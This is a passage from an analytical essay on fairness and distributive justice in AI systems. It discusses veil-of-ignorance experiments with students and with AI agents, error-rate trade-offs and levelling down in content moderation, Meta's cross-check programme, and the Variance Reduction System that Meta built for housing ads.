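| 1 | 21,600 | 12,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 13,000 | 15,000 |
| 3 | 21,200 | 14,000 | 17,000 |
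| 4 | 18,200 | 15,000 | 6,000 |

The four principles on offer each pick a different distribution:

- The highest average picks distribution 1.
- The highest average with a gap of at most $15,000 between top and bottom picks distribution 2.
- The highest average with a minimum of $14,000 picks distribution 3.
- The highest minimum, which is Rawls's principle, picks distribution 4.

The limit on the gap leaves the poorest households with $13,000, $1,000 less than they get in distribution 3. A rule based only on the gap can therefore hurt the poorest households, even though it seems to protect them.

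Of the 81 groups that made a choice, 78% chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose the highest average alone, and only one chose the highest minimum. Few groups wanted to limit the gap between high and low incomes. One student complained that a limit was "going to keep us low", and others thought it would stop people from earning as much as they could. Participants wanted a minimum because they did not want anyone to starve and knew they might be poor themselves. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) had reported the same preference in earlier experiments.

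These results are more consistent with Weidinger's than they first appear. A person who wants a decent minimum and a high average may choose to help the worst-off when the only alternative guarantees no minimum. The preference for helping the worst-off in the tree game is therefore weak evidence that people want maximin.

The students' favourite principle is the rule that selected P2 when the threshold was 45. They disagreed about how high the minimum should be. The average choice was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American universities, and $19,733 in Warsaw. For an AI assistant, a difference of that size in the threshold could easily determine whether the rule selects P1 or P4.

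### AI agents behind the veil

In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They told the agents to behave like college students, gave them the same four principles, and had them take turns discussing the choice before a secret vote. The main run used three Gemini 2.5 models. Other runs changed the models or the language of the instructions.

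| Groups | Average with a minimum | Highest minimum | Highest average | Limited gap | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human students | 23 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| AI agents, main run | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| AI agents, Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| AI agents, other US models | 21 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| AI agents, Spanish | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

Deck and colleagues conclude that AI groups agree more readily than human groups do, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The seven human groups that did not agree appear to be the seven Polish groups that Frohlich and Oppenheimer describe, whose experimenters mistakenly made them vote after five minutes. Every North American group reached agreement. Among the groups that agreed, 23 of 27 human groups and 29 of 30 AI groups chose the average with a minimum.

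The differences between models matter more for a designer, because a company that let AI agents deliberate about how to treat its users could get a different principle by changing the model. Groups of Chinese models chose Rawls's principle almost as often as the average with a minimum, while the Gemini groups in the main run never chose Rawls's principle. The agents had no real income at stake, and they may have learned about the original experiment from their training data.

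### Attitudes to unequal treatment by algorithms

People outside these experiments usually know, or think they know, which group they belong to. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked people about three kinds of algorithm. Whatever their politics or identity, people approved of algorithms that ignore demographic groups and condemned those that favour the privileged. They were divided over affirmative algorithms, which favour marginalised groups to redress past injustice, partly because they disagreed about which groups, if any, are marginalised.

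Two people behind a veil of ignorance, who don't know their own race or class, can still disagree about which groups face discrimination, and therefore about whom a developer should help.

These attitudes also do not show whether people would accept levelling down, because an affirmative algorithm gives somebody an advantage, whereas levelling down helps nobody. Someone could reject affirmative algorithms because they treat groups differently, yet accept a uniform reduction in quality. Another person could support affirmative algorithms but think it absurd to make an assistant worse for everyone. A more direct test would add a third instruction to the tree game, telling the assistant to remove trees from the dense fields until all the harvests were equal. Researchers would also have to tell participants that nobody else would get the trees, since otherwise they might support the removal as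 redistribution.

### What these choices prove

Frohlich and Oppenheimer think impartial choices in a laboratory have ethical weight, because philosophers who imagine an impartial choice bring their own biases, while people with different lives can correct one another in a group. They therefore checked whether their students' backgrounds could explain the results. Polish and North American students differed in age, economic aspirations and views about luck, but the two sets of groups chose similar principles. This is some evidence that the preference for a minimum does not come from one political culture, though all participants were university students.

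But impartial people can still agree on a wrong principle, for example because nobody has thought of a good objection to it. Deck and colleagues warn against treating human consensus as proof of what is right, and Weidinger and colleagues accept that their results cannot settle a moral question.

The veil also turns four people's fields into four possible futures for one person. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's case of Cathy, the child who may or may not become disabled, suggests that this difference matters. Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch in which people behind a veil gave more priority to the worst-off when the choice affected others than when it affected only themselves. People who treat the choice purely as a gamble could therefore give the worst-off too little weight.

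The best argument for the veil is that it is a fair way to decide. A developer has to adopt some policy for users who disagree about justice, and a choice behind the veil at least stops better-served users from voting for their own advantage. The developer could then tell users who do badly that people chose the policy without knowing who would lose. This justification would be stronger if the people choosing understood what it is like to be badly served. Weidinger and colleagues recruited only fluent English speakers living in the United Kingdom, so their sample left out many of the people AI assistants are likely to serve worst.

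## Equal rules and equal error rates in content moderation

Content moderation systems make mistakes, removing some harmless posts and leaving some harmful ones up. A change that spares one person a wrongful removal can expose someone else to abuse. A platform could pursue equality in two quite different ways. It can apply the same rules to everyone, or it can adjust its system until every group suffers mistakes at the same rate.

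### From a score to a removal

A moderation classifier gives each post a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to break the rules. The platform picks a threshold and either removes posts that score above it or sends them to human reviewers. Lowering the threshold catches more of the posts that break the rules, which raises recall. It also removes more harmless posts, which raises the false positive rate and usually lowers precision (the share of removals that are correct).

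Suppose groups A and B each write 1,000 posts, and the classifier has 80% recall and 80% precision in both groups. The only difference is that A's members break the rules twice as often.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 100 | 50 |
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 80 | 40 |
| Harmless posts | 900 | 950 |
| Harmless posts removed | 20 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 2.2% | 1.1% |

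By two reasonable measures the classifier works equally well for both groups, yet a harmless post is about twice as likely to come down if its author belongs to A. This is a matter of arithmetic. If a share p of a group's posts break the rules, and the classifier has recall r and precision q, then

false positive rate = r × (1 − q)/q × p/(1 − p)

If a classifier has the same recall and precision in both groups, but the share of posts that break the rules differs between them, its false positive rates must differ too, unless it never removes a harmless post.

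Developers therefore have to choose which kind of equality they want. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2023) discusses two common choices. Demographic parity would require the platform to remove the same share of each group's posts, whether or not the posts break the rules. In the example, this could mean removing 50 more posts from B, at least 40 of which would be harmless, because only 10 of B's rule-breaking posts are still up. Equalised odds, which requires equal recall and equal false positive rates, is more plausible here because it concerns only the system's mistakes.

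One way to equalise the false positive rates is to raise B's rate to A's. The platform would remove about 11 more of B's harmless posts without restoring any of A's. This is levelling down, as with the software fault that ruined good answers. It also creates a new inequality, because B's precision would fall to about 65%, meaning that roughly a third of the removals in B would be mistakes, compared with a fifth in A.

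The platform could instead raise the threshold for A until it removes only about 10 of A's harmless posts. A's speakers would be better off, but some of the 80 rule-breaking posts it now catches would stay up. With a given classifier, reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other.

### Why fairness methods level down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that standard methods for making models fairer often do something similar to deleting harmless posts to make two numbers match, which few developers would do deliberately. Requiring equal rates doesn't specify what the shared rate should be. A platform has equal removal rates if it removes 5% of each group's posts, and also if it removes all of them or none. Developers normally set the shared rate by choosing the most accurate model that is equal enough, and the way to gain equality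 with the least loss of accuracy is to change the most uncertain decisions in both groups.

Suppose a platform removes every post that is more likely than not to break the rules, and wants to narrow the gap in removals between two equally large groups by two posts. It could restore two posts in the group that loses more:

- The most doubtful one has a 55% chance of breaking the rules. Leaving it up is wrong 55% of the time and removing it is wrong 45% of the time, so restoring it adds 0.1 expected mistakes.
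- The next has a 65% chance, so restoring it adds 0.3, which makes 0.4 in total.

Alternatively, the platform could restore only the most doubtful post and remove one from the other group that has a 45% chance of breaking the rules. Each change adds 0.1 expected mistakes, or 0.2 in total. A method that maximises accuracy will therefore remove the other group's post. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that this kind of strategy is optimal when a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities.

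The harm is clearest in the example of software that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. The developer can reclassify borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans. Beyond some point, reclassifying more of them would cause too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by reclassifying borderline white patients as low risk, but the software would then miss more cancers among white patients without helping any Black patients.

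Mittelstadt and colleagues tested two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, using the toolkits' own example code. In Fairlearn, they trained models on census data and required equal rates of positive predictions for men and women, then equal recall, then equal accuracy on negative cases. Each time, the method raised the figure for the group with the lower one and reduced it for the other group. A method in IBM's toolkit did the same. Some of that toolkit's other examples did not make the model fairer, even on its training data.

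These tests do not show levelling down in the strict sense, because one group gained each time. Mittelstadt and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any loss to the better-served group that was not needed for the other group's gain. Such a loss also matters to the worse-served group, because it lets the developer close the gap while helping them less. If women start at 10% and men at 30%, meeting at 20% gives women only half the gain they would get from rising to 30%. Developers can easily overlook this, since they usually report overall accuracy and a single figure for the gap, which is zero whether the groups meet at 30%, 20% or 10%.

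In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise features such as eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities, and compared accuracy for people labelled male with accuracy for everyone else. The existing fairness methods they tried narrowed the gap by lowering accuracy for both groups, much as the move from P4 to P5 left both groups of users with less.

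A large network can fit its training data almost perfectly, so during training there is hardly any gap in error rates between groups for a fairness method to correct. The gap appears when the network is applied to new photographs, and its size depends on how well the network generalises. A method can still shrink the gap by making the network less accurate for everyone, since a classifier that guesses at random is equally bad for every group.

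Zietlow and colleagues improved accuracy by generating additional training pictures. With 10,000 original photographs, accuracy rose slightly, from 85.7% to 85.9% for the worse-served group and from 89.4% to 89.6% overall. But the gap in recall between the groups, a standard measure of unfairness, widened from 23.2 to 25.0 percentage points. A developer who compared the two models only by that gap would have chosen the less accurate one. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its error rate for the worst-served group and collecting more data on that group.

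### A minimum for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a similar remedy, which they call minimum rate constraints. The developer requires the system to reach a minimum level for every group, such as 80% recall, but the levels need not be equal. Worsening performance for the better-served group never helps to meet this requirement.

They demonstrated the idea on the census data by giving men and women separate thresholds and looking for the combinations with the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. When they required equal rates of positive predictions, the men's rate fell steadily as they tightened the requirement. When they required a minimum rate instead, the women's rate rose until it reached the men's, and then both rose together. A lower minimum raised the women's rate to the level it had reached under the equality requirement, while the men's rate and accuracy stayed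 the same. Reaching a given degree of equality purely by levelling up typically reduces overall accuracy more.

A minimum also has to guarantee something that benefits people. Weerts and colleagues point out that a loan harms an applicant who cannot repay it, so approving more of a group's applications may not make the group better off. In moderation, a platform could guarantee high recall for every group by removing everything, or a low false positive rate by removing nothing, so it would need both a minimum recall and a maximum false positive rate.

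A classifier may be unable to meet both guarantees. With a maximum false positive rate of 1.5%, the platform in the example could remove at most 13 of A's harmless posts instead of 20, and A's recall might then fall below 80%. The platform would have to improve its classifier, pay for more human review, or decide which guarantee matters more. Nothing would change for B's members, because their false positive rate is already below the maximum.

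Whichever goal a developer adopts, the best way to pursue it will probably involve different thresholds for different groups. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, proved this for a wide range of goals, including equality, maximin, the priority view and a sufficient minimum. They also found that some of the best thresholds select people with lower probabilities over people with higher ones. A platform that insisted on equal precision could in principle remove a group's doubtful posts while leaving its worst ones up. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* reports that some constraints meant to increase fairness make certain subgroups significantly worse off.

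### What can be said for parity

Defenders of equal error rates can argue that the platform has a duty to equalise them. This view is a form of deontic egalitarianism. It holds that the platform wrongs A's members if it exposes them to twice the risk of wrongful removal without a good reason.

Whether this view permits levelling down depends, as with other deontic views, on what the duty is. Removing 11 more of B's harmless posts would fulfil a duty to impose equal risks, but not a duty to lower A's risk where the platform reasonably can. In practice, a duty to lower A's risk is close to a minimum rate constraint, except that the standard is B's rate.

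Reasoning from behind the veil of ignorance also counts against raising B's rate. Someone who knew only that they had written one of the 1,850 harmless posts would have a 1.6% chance of losing it under the original system and a 2.2% chance after levelling down. The highest risk either group faces would be 2.2% in both cases, so maximin gives no reason to prefer the change, and someone who cares about the average risk has a reason to reject it.

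*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* gives parity a more modest role. No real system achieves its ideal, which in moderation might be that every harmless post stays up, so some people will get less than they should. If those people come disproportionately from one group, that is a sign of structural injustice. On this account, a developer should check both how far the system falls short and who is affected. Levelling down spreads the shortfall more evenly but also increases it, so it hardly counts as a solution.

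Mittelstadt and colleagues agree that gaps are a useful warning that a system may be harming a group, but they object to using those gaps to choose which model to release.

They also accept that levelling down can be justified as a protest. After opponents of same-sex marriage went to court, Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the dispute over state law was settled. Gay and lesbian residents understood this as support, because the county was refusing to take part in an unequal system and meant the measure to be temporary. A developer could similarly withhold a model from everyone until it works for a neglected group. But a platform that quietly deletes 11 more harmless posts doesn't pressure anyone to make improvements.

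### Wrongful removals by dialect and language

Platforms publish little about their mistakes, so much of the evidence comes from researchers who run classifiers on labelled posts. *How AI Fails* (2025) compares a toxicity model's scores for posts in African American English and in standard American English. The false positive rate was higher for African American English at every threshold except the extremes, so no useful single threshold would have closed the gap. The median score for posts in African American English was only about 0.05, so the gap does not mean that the model would remove most of them.

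Software that detects emotions makes similar mistakes. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), the SpanEmo model had a false positive rate of 25% on posts with few features of African American dialect and 60% on posts with many. Additional training that accounted for the dialect made results fairer without causing major errors on other posts. This is good evidence that developers can make error rates more equal by reducing the higher one, although detecting emotions is a different task from moderation.

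Part of the problem comes from the data used to train classifiers. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, cites a finding by Sap and colleagues that typical features of African American English correlate more strongly with hate-speech labels than features of white-aligned English do. Poor sampling makes this worse. In one dataset, a single author wrote 90% of the racist tweets, so a classifier could easily learn that person's habits instead of what racism looks like.

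Biased labels also distort the error rates that researchers use to detect bias. Suppose 30 of the 100 group A posts labelled as rule-breaking are harmless posts in dialect that the labellers misunderstood, and the classifier removes 24 of these. The platform would count those 24 as correct removals, but A's members would be losing 44 of their 930 harmless posts, or 4.7%, more than twice the measured rate of 2.2%. Equalising the measured rates would leave much of the real gap in place.

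Another complication is that groups write different kinds of posts. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested language models on statements about various groups. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. With wording controlled, so that mainly the group differed, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points (confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8). Eight of GLM's 13 mistakes about Black people involved slurs that the group had reclaimed.

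A developer might conclude that the model treats the groups almost equally and that the original test was unbalanced. This reasonably answers the charge that the model reacts to the word "Black", but it does not help a Black user whose friendly post is removed. If people in one group more often write posts that a model wrongly flags, they will lose more posts even when the model treats identical sentences identically. The gaps in missed hate speech, by contrast, mostly persisted after the researchers controlled for wording, so the models also protected some groups less well than others. Models can also wrongly flag people who respond to abuse. A model called MiniMax did this to 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it.

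The best evidence on actual enforcement suggests that Twitter's main failure was leaving hateful posts up. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all posted on one day in September 2022. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter had removed them only slightly more often than other tweets, while scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets. The researchers found no relation between a hateful tweet's language and its chance of removal, but hateful tweets are so rare that the study could only have detected large differences.

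Classifiers alone could not have solved the problem. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall, and performance was particularly poor for non-European languages. Even GPT-5.1, which came out three years after the tweets, achieved high recall only with very low precision, though newer models may do better.

Much of the difficulty is that hate speech is rare. About 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, and roughly half of these were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. A platform that removed the top 3.2% of 100,000 tweets would delete around 145 hateful tweets and 3,055 others. The 80% precision in the example of groups A and B is therefore much higher than is realistic for hate speech.

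Human reviewers can check the highest-scoring posts instead. Tonneau and colleagues simulated this with the reported numbers of moderators and found that hateful tweets in English, French and German would reach meaningfully fewer people, while those in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would spread almost unchecked. About 1,000 moderators were enough for good results in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many because of the volume of posts and the weaker classifier. Giving each language the same number of moderators would therefore protect users very unequally.

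The simulation also suggests that a platform could afford to equalise protection across languages by improving it where it is weakest. Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages combined.

### Speakers and the people their posts harm

A low false positive rate protects people who write posts, while high recall protects people who are attacked in posts and may never have written anything on the platform. A platform that compares only the people who post can misjudge who gains from a change.

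The platform would probably raise B's false positive rate by lowering B's threshold rather than by deleting harmless posts at random. It would then also catch some of the 10 rule-breaking posts it currently misses, which would benefit the people those posts attack, so the change might not be levelling down. But whether catching a few more abusive posts is worth losing 11 harmless ones does not depend on A's error rate. If it is worth it, the platform should have lowered B's threshold already.

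The people whose posts are removed and the people harmed by posts often belong to the same group. Suppose A's members share a dialect and direct much of the abuse they write at one another. If the platform raises A's removal threshold, it might leave up 10 more harmless posts and 10 more abusive ones. A's false positive rate would match B's, but a woman in A who sees more threats might be much worse off. The same problem arose for Zhang's proposal to treat Black defendants more leniently, since the victims of further crimes may live in the defendants' neighbourhoods.

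A prioritarian would ask how badly off these people are and how much each mistake would harm them. Deleting a joke usually matters less than leaving up a credible threat, but a wrongly deleted post may be a warning about violence or a journalist's report from a war zone. This favours thresholds that depend on the type of violation. The platform could apply the same rules to every speaker, acting on a likely threat at a fairly low score and having a person check it quickly, but requiring a much higher score before it removes an insult.

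Equal rules also let users find out in advance what they may post. Separate thresholds for groups would require the platform to guess each user's race or dialect, and many of the guesses would be wrong. Abusers could also imitate the spelling of whichever group had the more lenient threshold. But a platform cannot guarantee equal rules just by leaving group membership out of the data. Wilms and Heitz give an example in which a trained system applied different thresholds to different groups without access to that information.

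A rule that applies to everyone can still affect one group far more than others. A ban on a slur applies to all users, but it prevents members of the targeted group from using the word among themselves. Banning the slur only when it is used to attack someone avoids this effect, and the rule still applies to all users. The platform then needs a classifier or reviewers that can tell the two uses apart. This costs money, but it makes no other speaker worse off and protects the slur's targets just as well, provided the new system is accurate.

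### Extra review for prominent accounts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has openly treated some users differently through a programme called cross-check. Soon after the *Wall Street Journal* published leaked documents about cross-check, the company asked the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, for advice on whom to include and how to run the programme (Facebook, *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*, 2021). According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*, the leaked documents showed that the programme covered millions of accounts and had allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have taken down.

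The Oversight Board's 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* explains how the programme worked. If a moderator or an automated system decided that an ordinary user's post broke the rules, Meta usually removed it. If the user was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up while a regional team reviewed it. If that team also found a violation, the post stayed up while a more senior team reviewed it, and sometimes the company's leadership made the final decision. Any reviewer who thought the post was acceptable could end the process.

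A post could get up to four extra reviews this way, which gave rule-breaking posts several chances to stay up. If each reviewer had an independent 10% chance of wrongly clearing such a post, it would stay up 19% of the time with two extra reviews and 34% with four.

Listed users also got better-informed decisions. Cross-check sent only about 0.01% of the content that Meta identified for enforcement to reviewers who could consider its context or make an exception because it was newsworthy. Listed users' posts always went to such reviewers before Meta removed them. Meta said that the same policies applied to everyone. The Oversight Board called this misleading because most users had little chance of benefiting from all of those policies.

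Meta had good reason to worry about mistakes, because it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day and even 99% accuracy would have meant a million errors. It can also make sense to check some accounts more carefully, since wrongly deleting a news outlet's report deprives all its readers of it. But a large audience also makes it more harmful to leave up a post that should be removed. Most people who see a post see it soon after it appears, yet decisions about listed users' posts took more than five days on average, and the longest took 222 days. In one case, a footballer reportedly shared intimate images of another person without consent, and the video had 56 million views before Meta removed it.

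Meta told the Board that cross-check protected voices such as journalists in conflict zones, but the Board found that business interests shaped the programme more. Meta prioritised accounts partly by how senior an executive would have to get involved if it made a mistake. It had no systematic way of identifying the journalists and human rights defenders who most needed protection. Relational egalitarians would object to this even if every decision had been correct, because the company gave more weight to people who could complain to its leaders.

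Ending the extra review would have meant that listed users lost more harmless posts, but it would not have been mere levelling down, because moving the reviewers to everyone else's posts would have made some ordinary users better off. In 2021, Meta introduced a second kind of review for posts by any user, which an algorithm selected partly by how likely the removal was to be a mistake. The same regional teams handled both kinds and had to review listed users' posts first. If nobody reviewed an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta applied the original penalty. When reviewers did check these posts, they found that about 70% to 80% did not break the rules.

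The programme's benefit to listed users is harder to determine. The share of their flagged posts that reviewers cleared varied between 30% and 90% over a year. The extra review mainly saved harmless posts when that share was 90%, but mainly kept rule-breaking posts up for longer when it was 30%. Meta gave the Board no data showing whether decisions under cross-check were more accurate than ordinary ones.

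The Board still recommended treating some users differently. Its 32 recommendations included giving users whose speech matters for human rights priority over business partners and reviewing their posts separately. Meta should also remove or hide the most harmful posts while reviewers considered them, the Board said, and employ enough reviewers for the posts it selected. These changes would mostly improve treatment for some users rather than worsen it for others, and Meta would bear much of the cost.

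Meta agreed to implement 11 of the recommendations fully and 15 partly, said it would consider one more, and rejected the other five. It promised to clear the backlog and to separate business partners from public-interest accounts where possible. But it refused to let users apply for extra protection or to mark listed accounts publicly, because it feared that bad actors would exploit the system or target those accounts. It also refused to publish how many views rule-breaking posts received while awaiting review, which would show how much the extra protection for listed users harms other people. The list-based review continued, and in April 2024 Meta renamed it Secondary Sensitive Entity Review.

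One of the disagreements was about equal rules. The Board suggested that Meta look at how often reviewers had cleared posts in each language or under each policy, and use this to decide how quickly and severely to act on new posts. Meta agreed to study these rates but not to base decisions on them, arguing that it would be inequitable to generalise about a region and that reviewers might presume guilt. This is a good reason not to remove posts faster merely because of their language, but it doesn't justify ignoring a language in which reviewers keep finding mistaken removals. Meta could send more posts in that language to human reviewers before removing them, which would reduce wrongful removals without presuming that anyone had broken the rules.

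## Dividing opportunities, capacity and access among users

Meta also decides who sees advertisements for homes, jobs and loans. An advertiser can ask for a mixed audience and still reach mostly one group, because Meta's software shows each ad to the people it predicts will respond. In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that this process discriminated in housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), it paid a $115,054 penalty and had to build what became the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts who sees a housing ad while it runs.

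### How Meta's system changes who sees an ad

The system starts with the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. It weights people by how many ads they saw, so someone who scrolls all day counts for more than someone who logs in once a week. This gives each group an eligible share. The system then compares the eligible shares with the groups' actual shares of the ad's impressions (the times it appeared on someone's screen):

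variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but men get 0.4 of the impressions and women get 0.6. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience.

Meta moves impressions by changing bids. Each time it can show someone an ad, it holds an auction and scores each ad as follows:

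total value = bid × estimated chance that the person responds + quality score

An ad with a bid of 10, a 3% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.1 scores 0.40, so it loses to a rival that scores 0.45. If the system raises the bid by 20%, the ad scores 0.46 and wins. The software that raises or lowers bids uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement of the ad's variance, but does not receive the viewer's race or gender. Meta measures variance by race using estimates based on users' surnames and postcodes. Advertisers usually just set a budget and let Meta bid for them, so they never see the adjustment.

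Meta must keep variance by race to 10% or less for at least 81% of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions, and variance by sex to 10% or less for at least 91.7% of them. Guidehouse, a firm that Meta pays and the Justice Department approved, checks the figures. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reported that 85.5% of these ads met the limit for race and 95.1% met the limit for sex from May to August 2024. Meta also met all its other targets.

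A platform could meet these targets without giving anyone better access to housing. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the targets count impressions rather than people. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women have equal shares. The targets also count a small ad as much as a huge one. Meta can leave 19% of the larger housing ads outside the 10% limit for race, and these can be the biggest ones. In a sample of almost 33,000 political ads, the biggest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. The paper does not show that Meta took advantage of this, and Guidehouse did not have to check for it.

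The targets also set no minimum for how many people an ad reaches, so Meta could balance an audience by showing the ad to fewer people in every group.

### What happened to reach and cost

Imana and colleagues tested the system by buying ads. They ran 36 pairs of campaigns. The two campaigns in each pair had the same ad, the same budget and similar audiences, but one was declared to be a housing ad, which switched the system on. The six ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. The researchers used half the pairs to measure variance by race and half to measure it by gender.

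Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 pairs where it was below 5%. Variance by gender was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system, so there was less to correct.

The researchers' method of estimating the eligible shares favours the system. They could not see Meta's own figures, so they used the average delivery of the ads that ran with the system on. Those ads will tend to be close to their own average whatever Meta's target was. But independent data support the estimate, which put the eligible audience at 42% Black and 58% white. The accounts that Meta matched to the researchers' lists were 43% Black and 57% white.

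The system also reduced mean reach, the average number of different people who saw each ad, by 9.82% and raised the cost per person reached by 12.02%. These are largely the same finding, because a fixed budget reaches about 11% fewer people when each one costs 12% more.

The researchers looked more closely at the hair-product ad, which they expected Meta to show mostly to Black women. In four of the six comparisons for this ad, both groups lost exposure when the system was on. This is levelling down in the strict sense if the outcome is exposure to the ad. Three of the four compared men with women and only one compared Black and white users, so there is little evidence of levelling down between races.

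Each campaign also had a budget of only $20 and ran for one day. The system took a few hours to start working, so a month-long campaign could turn out differently. The ads were unlike real housing ads. The researchers avoided those because Meta requires advertisers to declare them, which would have left no copy to run without the system. They also gave the two copies in each pair separate audiences so that the copies wouldn't bid against each other. Some of the difference in cost could therefore come from other advertisers wanting one audience more than the other, although the researchers repeated each test on three audiences.

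They then tried a simpler method, splitting a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of comparisons with a single $20 campaign under Meta's system, the split budget reached more people in every group. So Meta could probably have balanced audiences at a lower cost. The experiment does not show that balancing audiences costs nothing, because it compared the split budget with Meta's system rather than with ordinary delivery.

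Housing advertisers could not copy this method, because the settlement bars Meta from offering them targeting options that describe race or sex. Meta would have to divide the budget itself, using its existing estimates of users' race. Imana and colleagues also suggest that an ad's total impressions should not be allowed to fall and that Meta should bear part of the cost. A minimum reach for each group would protect users better than a minimum total, for the same reason that minimum rates protect them better than equal error rates in moderation.

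### When a smaller audience is no loss

Levelling down exposure to a housing ad does not necessarily level down results, because users may be competing for the same home, much like applicants competing for a fixed number of jobs. Suppose an ad for one flat would normally reach 600 white users and 400 Black users, but under Meta's system it reaches 390 of each. Both groups have lost exposure, but one household will still get the flat. If everyone who sees the ad has an equal chance, the chance that the flat goes to a Black user rises from 40% to 50%.

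The same change would be worse for an ad offering something to everybody who qualifies, such as a free training course with unlimited places. Ten fewer Black users and 210 fewer white users would hear about the course, and nobody else would benefit from their missing it. A regulator that wants to help the worse-served group should therefore care mostly about each group's share of the audience when the opportunity is scarce, and about the number of people reached when it is not.

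More exposure can even be bad for people. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, alleges in a lawsuit that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public non-profit colleges towards white users. In July 2025 a court in Washington, D.C., refused to dismiss the case, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising* (2025). If the allegation is true, showing both groups the same number of college ads would not solve the problem. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* notes that Meta's system for housing ads does not cover education, so it would not help either.

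Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where its effect was apparently much weaker. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair-product ad to be a housing ad, 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. When they declared it to be a job or credit ad, the figure was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% without the system. They tested only one ad this way, but the result suggests that the legal targets for housing strengthened the system's effect.

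Those targets may no longer apply. In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, had no filings between that month and November 2025, so neither side had asked the court to end or extend the agreement by then. Meta still had a special category for housing ads in September 2026, according to an archive of its help pages by ConductAtlas (2026). That does not show that Meta still adjusts bids, because the category also limits how advertisers can target ads, and those limits are older than the settlement.

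### Counting what people already have

Meta's system aims to give each group its expected share of an ad's impressions, whether or not its members already have good homes. *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, by contrast, assumes each person starts with some level of welfare and judges a division by what people have in the end.

Suppose a school has eight sessions with a tutoring assistant to divide between two students. Leila starts at 10 and Hugh starts at 50. The table shows where they finish in two cases. In the first, each session adds 10 for either student. In the second, each session still adds 10 for Hugh but only 5 for Leila, because the assistant works badly in her language.

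| Sessions (Leila, Hugh) | Final levels if a session adds 10 for both | Final levels if it adds 5 for Leila and 10 for Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 8 | 10, 130 | 10, 130 |
| 4, 4 | 50, 90 | 30, 90 |
| 6, 2 | 70, 70 | 40, 70 |
| 8, 0 | 90, 50 | 50, 50 |

If a session adds 10 points for each of them, equal shares leave Hugh 40 points ahead, as before. Giving Leila six sessions makes them equal and keeps the total at 140, as in every row, so even a utilitarian has no objection.

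Equality reduces the total much more when Leila learns less from each session. The students finish level only if she gets all eight sessions, which makes the total 100, compared with 120 if they split the sessions equally and 140 if Hugh gets them all. Maximin also gives Leila all eight. A prioritarian who uses the logarithm would give her five or six, which score the same. The best solution is to make the assistant work better in Leila's language, since that raises her level without taking sessions from Hugh.

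A school that owes its students only equal shares would give each of them four sessions. It would have to give Leila more only if it also had a duty to make up for a disadvantage it may not have caused.

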